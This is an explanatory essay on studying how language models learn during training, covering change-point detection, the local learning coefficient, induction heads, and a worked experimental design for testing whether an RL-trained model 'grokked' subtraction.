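They also used a software library called ruptures, which divides a record into segments that are as uniform as possible. On nine sets, the model began to prefer the correct sentences only later in training. For these, the change was placed at step 20,367 on average with CUSUM and at step 6,994 with ruptures.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that an average of only a few checkpoints is noisy, so this version of CUSUM tends to choose lines near the start or end of a run. Checkpoint spacing also matters, because Manna and colleagues saved checkpoints more often early in training and both methods weight every checkpoint equally, however long the gap before it.

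The spacing of checkpoints can affect where an analysis places a jump, even when the score never jumps. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model's score rises by five points every time the number of training steps doubles. We save ten checkpoints and find the dividing line that best splits their scores into two flat levels, which is the simplest form of the method in ruptures. If the checkpoints are at steps 200, 400, 800 and so on up to 102,400, the best line falls between steps 3,200 and 6,400. If they are at steps 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000, it falls between steps 30,000 and 40,000.

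Anyone who uses these methods should therefore check whether a smooth curve fits the record just as well and whether the change point stays in place when they leave out some checkpoints.

### Measuring what the score doesn't show

The progress measures for modular addition required researchers to work out the finished mechanism first. The local learning coefficient, written λ, doesn't. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce exactly the same behavior. Starting from a model's current weights, we ask how many nearby settings of the weights have almost the same loss. The coefficient describes how quickly this region shrinks as we get stricter about "almost". Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the formula is

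volume of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the minimum ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε form a disk with an area of πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², then y makes no difference, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disk shrinks to a hundredth of its area, but the strip shrinks only to a tenth. A lower λ therefore means that the weights can vary more while the loss stays low, which is one way a solution can be simple.

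In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. At each checkpoint, they let the weights vary randomly around their current values and measured how much the loss rose on average. They divided training into five stages, placing the boundaries where λ briefly leveled off.

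They then looked for other changes in the model. By step 900, it had learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Attention heads that attend to the previous token had developed by step 8,500, and induction heads, which the model uses to copy, had developed by step 17,000. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

Four of the five stages matched something recognizable, and training runs with other random seeds divided in similar ways. But the boundaries depend on how much the researchers smoothed the curve, on a small cutoff, and on measuring the rate of change against the logarithm of training time. Hoogland and colleagues also say they have not shown a causal link between λ and the model's abilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.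 For now, λ is more useful for suggesting where to look than for testing a claim about a particular skill.

### From a visible jump to a cause

Zhao suggests analyzing abrupt learning by identifying the visible event, tracking hidden variables, building a simple mathematical model of those variables, and testing the model by intervening. The best example in language models is probably Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it.

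1. They measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by taking its loss on the 500th token of a passage and subtracting its loss on the 50th. This score changed sharply during a short period of training.
2. They tracked the attention heads and found that induction heads formed in the same period.
3. A formula by Aoyama and colleagues later predicted when these heads start to form, using only the batch size and passage length, which developers know before training begins. This is less than Zhao asks for, because the formula gives the timing without describing how the heads develop.
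4. Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that an induction head no longer had to wait for a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned to benefit from earlier text, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner.

The last step, changing when induction heads can form, is the most convincing because it tests whether their formation caused the ability. Disabling a head in a trained model shows only that the model uses it now.

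Researchers who can't retrain a model can intervene at every saved checkpoint. Trott and a colleague studied how small language models process ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the time the models began to distinguish the meanings. Disabling those heads made no difference at early checkpoints, before the models could distinguish the meanings, but lowered performance at later ones. The effect was partial, especially in larger models, where other heads could serve a similar function.

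Hidden variables don't always show that an abrupt change is coming. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyzes a single attention head mathematically and finds that, as the amount of training data increases, copying appears abruptly with no earlier signal. The theory gives a formula for the amount of data at which this happens. Its approximations are most accurate for large models with strong regularization, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a flat progress measure rules out an imminent change.

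### The case for studying how models develop

Claims that a model practiced, grokked or suddenly improved are claims about how it learned. If a finished model subtracts perfectly, we can't tell from its answers whether it learned gradually or suddenly, or whether it learned from its own attempts or from examples.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI has to study how training produces a model's behavior. They think researchers too often treat finished models as fixed objects and patch unwanted behavior afterwards. They suggest judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training finishes, intervening during training, and designing the training to produce a chosen property.

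One example is neurons that respond to only one category of image. Researchers once saw these neurons as a promising way to understand networks, but later work showed that they could harm performance and were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it worked.

In another example, researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. The first results suggested that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the prediction. Biderman and colleagues admire this process because the hypothesis came before the experiments and could have failed.

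They also see averaging over random seeds as a choice to treat the differences between runs as noise. That is sensible for finding out what a training method usually does, but not for explaining why a particular model fails, since the failure may depend on its seed.

Some developers would answer that trial and error has worked extremely well without a theory, and some safety researchers would say that urgent problems can't wait for one. Biderman and colleagues accept much of this, and want to add to current methods rather than replace them. People who only need to know whether a model can subtract can just test it. But if they say it can subtract because it practiced, they need evidence from its training.

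Outsiders can rarely get this evidence for the most capable models. Few developers release checkpoints, so many studies use the same open families, such as Pythia and OLMo. Training a model with ten seeds also costs ten times as much as training it once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a cheaper approach by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. From this, they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Outsiders can also train several copies of one public checkpoint, though the copies share most of their training.

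### "After enough practice, the model grokked subtraction"

If someone says this about a small public model that researchers trained further with RL, they are making at least three hypotheses, and one set of experiments can test them all.

The task is to subtract one whole number from another that is at least as large and no greater than 999. There are 500,500 such problems. The researchers randomly choose 5,000 for training and withhold another 5,000 for testing, after removing any they find in the model's pretraining text. The model has to answer without writing out any working. At the start, it gets about 10% right, so RL has some correct answers to reinforce. Each run lasts 50,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 250.

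The first hypothesis is that practice helped, meaning that the model improved more by making scored attempts than it would have by reading the answers. The researchers train three groups of five copies, with different seeds and the same amount of computing power:

- The first group attempts the problems and gets a reward for each correct answer.
- The second group trains on the correct answers to the same problems.
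- The third group also attempts the problems, but gets a reward for any whole number, right or wrong.

They plot accuracy on the withheld problems against computing power, with one line for each copy. The hypothesis passes if every copy in the first group finishes at least ten percentage points above every copy in the other two groups. If the second group does as well as the first, reading the answers was enough. If the third group does as well as the first, the copies mostly learned how to present an answer, as many of the altered copies of Qwen2.5 did on MMLU.

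The second hypothesis is that the copies in the first group grokked. The researchers plot accuracy on the training problems and on the withheld problems against training steps, on a logarithmic axis. A copy counts as having grokked if it gets fewer than 20% of the withheld problems right when it reaches 99% on the training problems, and takes at least ten times as many steps to reach 99% on the withheld ones. The hypothesis passes if at least four of the five copies do this. It fails if the two curves rise together, or if accuracy on the withheld problems stays low. The result for a copy is undecided if it needs more than 5,000 steps to fit the training problems, because the run is then too short to show a tenfold delay.

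In this case, Zhao suggests training on more of the problems. This should shorten or remove the delay if it occurs because a small training set leaves the rule unclear. The researchers could repeat the runs with 50,000 training problems.

The third hypothesis is that the ability appeared suddenly. At each checkpoint, the researchers record the log-odds the model gives each correct digit and the share of whole answers it gets right. They plot both measures on linear and logarithmic axes, with a separate curve for each copy, because an average of five jumps at different times could look like a gradual rise. They also separate problems that require borrowing, such as 500 − 123, from those that don't, such as 579 − 123. Zhao warns that mixing easy and hard problems can produce a misleading overall curve.

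A copy passes if the middle half of its gain in log-odds takes less than 5% of the run and the number of steps less than doubles during that time. The second condition is needed because researchers could meet the first just by continuing the run long after the copy stopped improving. Again, at least four of the five copies have to pass. If only the whole-answer score jumps, strict scoring probably caused it. If the log-odds jump too, the researchers can transfer attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump to the one before it to find out what the model was missing.

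Suppose the first group's accuracy on the withheld problems rises from 10% to about 90%, and the other two groups finish far behind. Suppose also that accuracy on the training and withheld problems rises together and the log-odds climb steadily. The researchers could then write, "Scored attempts at 5,000 subtractions raised accuracy on new ones from 10% to about 90%, more than reading the answers did, with no delay and no jump." "Practice" would be a fair description of this result, but "grokked" would be wrong.

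### Objections to so much precision

The thresholds are arbitrary, because there is no natural boundary between a ninefold delay and a tenfold one. Fixing them in advance only prevents people from choosing the ones that suit their argument. The best remedy is to publish the full curves and check whether the conclusion also holds at 90% and 95%. A fiftyfold delay will probably still appear at those thresholds, but a 20% delay may not.

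Even a sensible threshold can produce an odd classification. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* assigns a checkpoint to the "working phase" if more than half of a certain set of its internal states are in that phase. The untrained model qualifies, with 89% of those states in the working phase. The paper puts it in the other phase because of a second measure, and openly reports doing so. That was probably the right decision, but a classification that depends on an exception made after seeing the result is weaker evidence than one that follows from the original rule.

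A precise definition can also miss what people meant. Someone who says that a model grokked subtraction may mean that it can explain borrowing, or that it recognizes when a word problem calls for subtraction, and the experiment tests neither ability. They would be right to reject the result as an answer to their question, but they would then have to say which ability they meant so that researchers could test it.

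The most serious objection is that a prediction can succeed even if people and models share no mechanism. Biderman and colleagues consider successful prediction necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because researchers might correctly forecast a new training run from the trend in earlier ones and still not know what causes the result. If varied exercises helped both pianists and models, the reason could be something about the exercises rather than any likeness between the learners. Interventions can help separate these explanations, but researchers can't copy attention patterns from one stage of a pianist's training to another. A shared mechanism will therefore be much harder to establish than a shared pattern of results.
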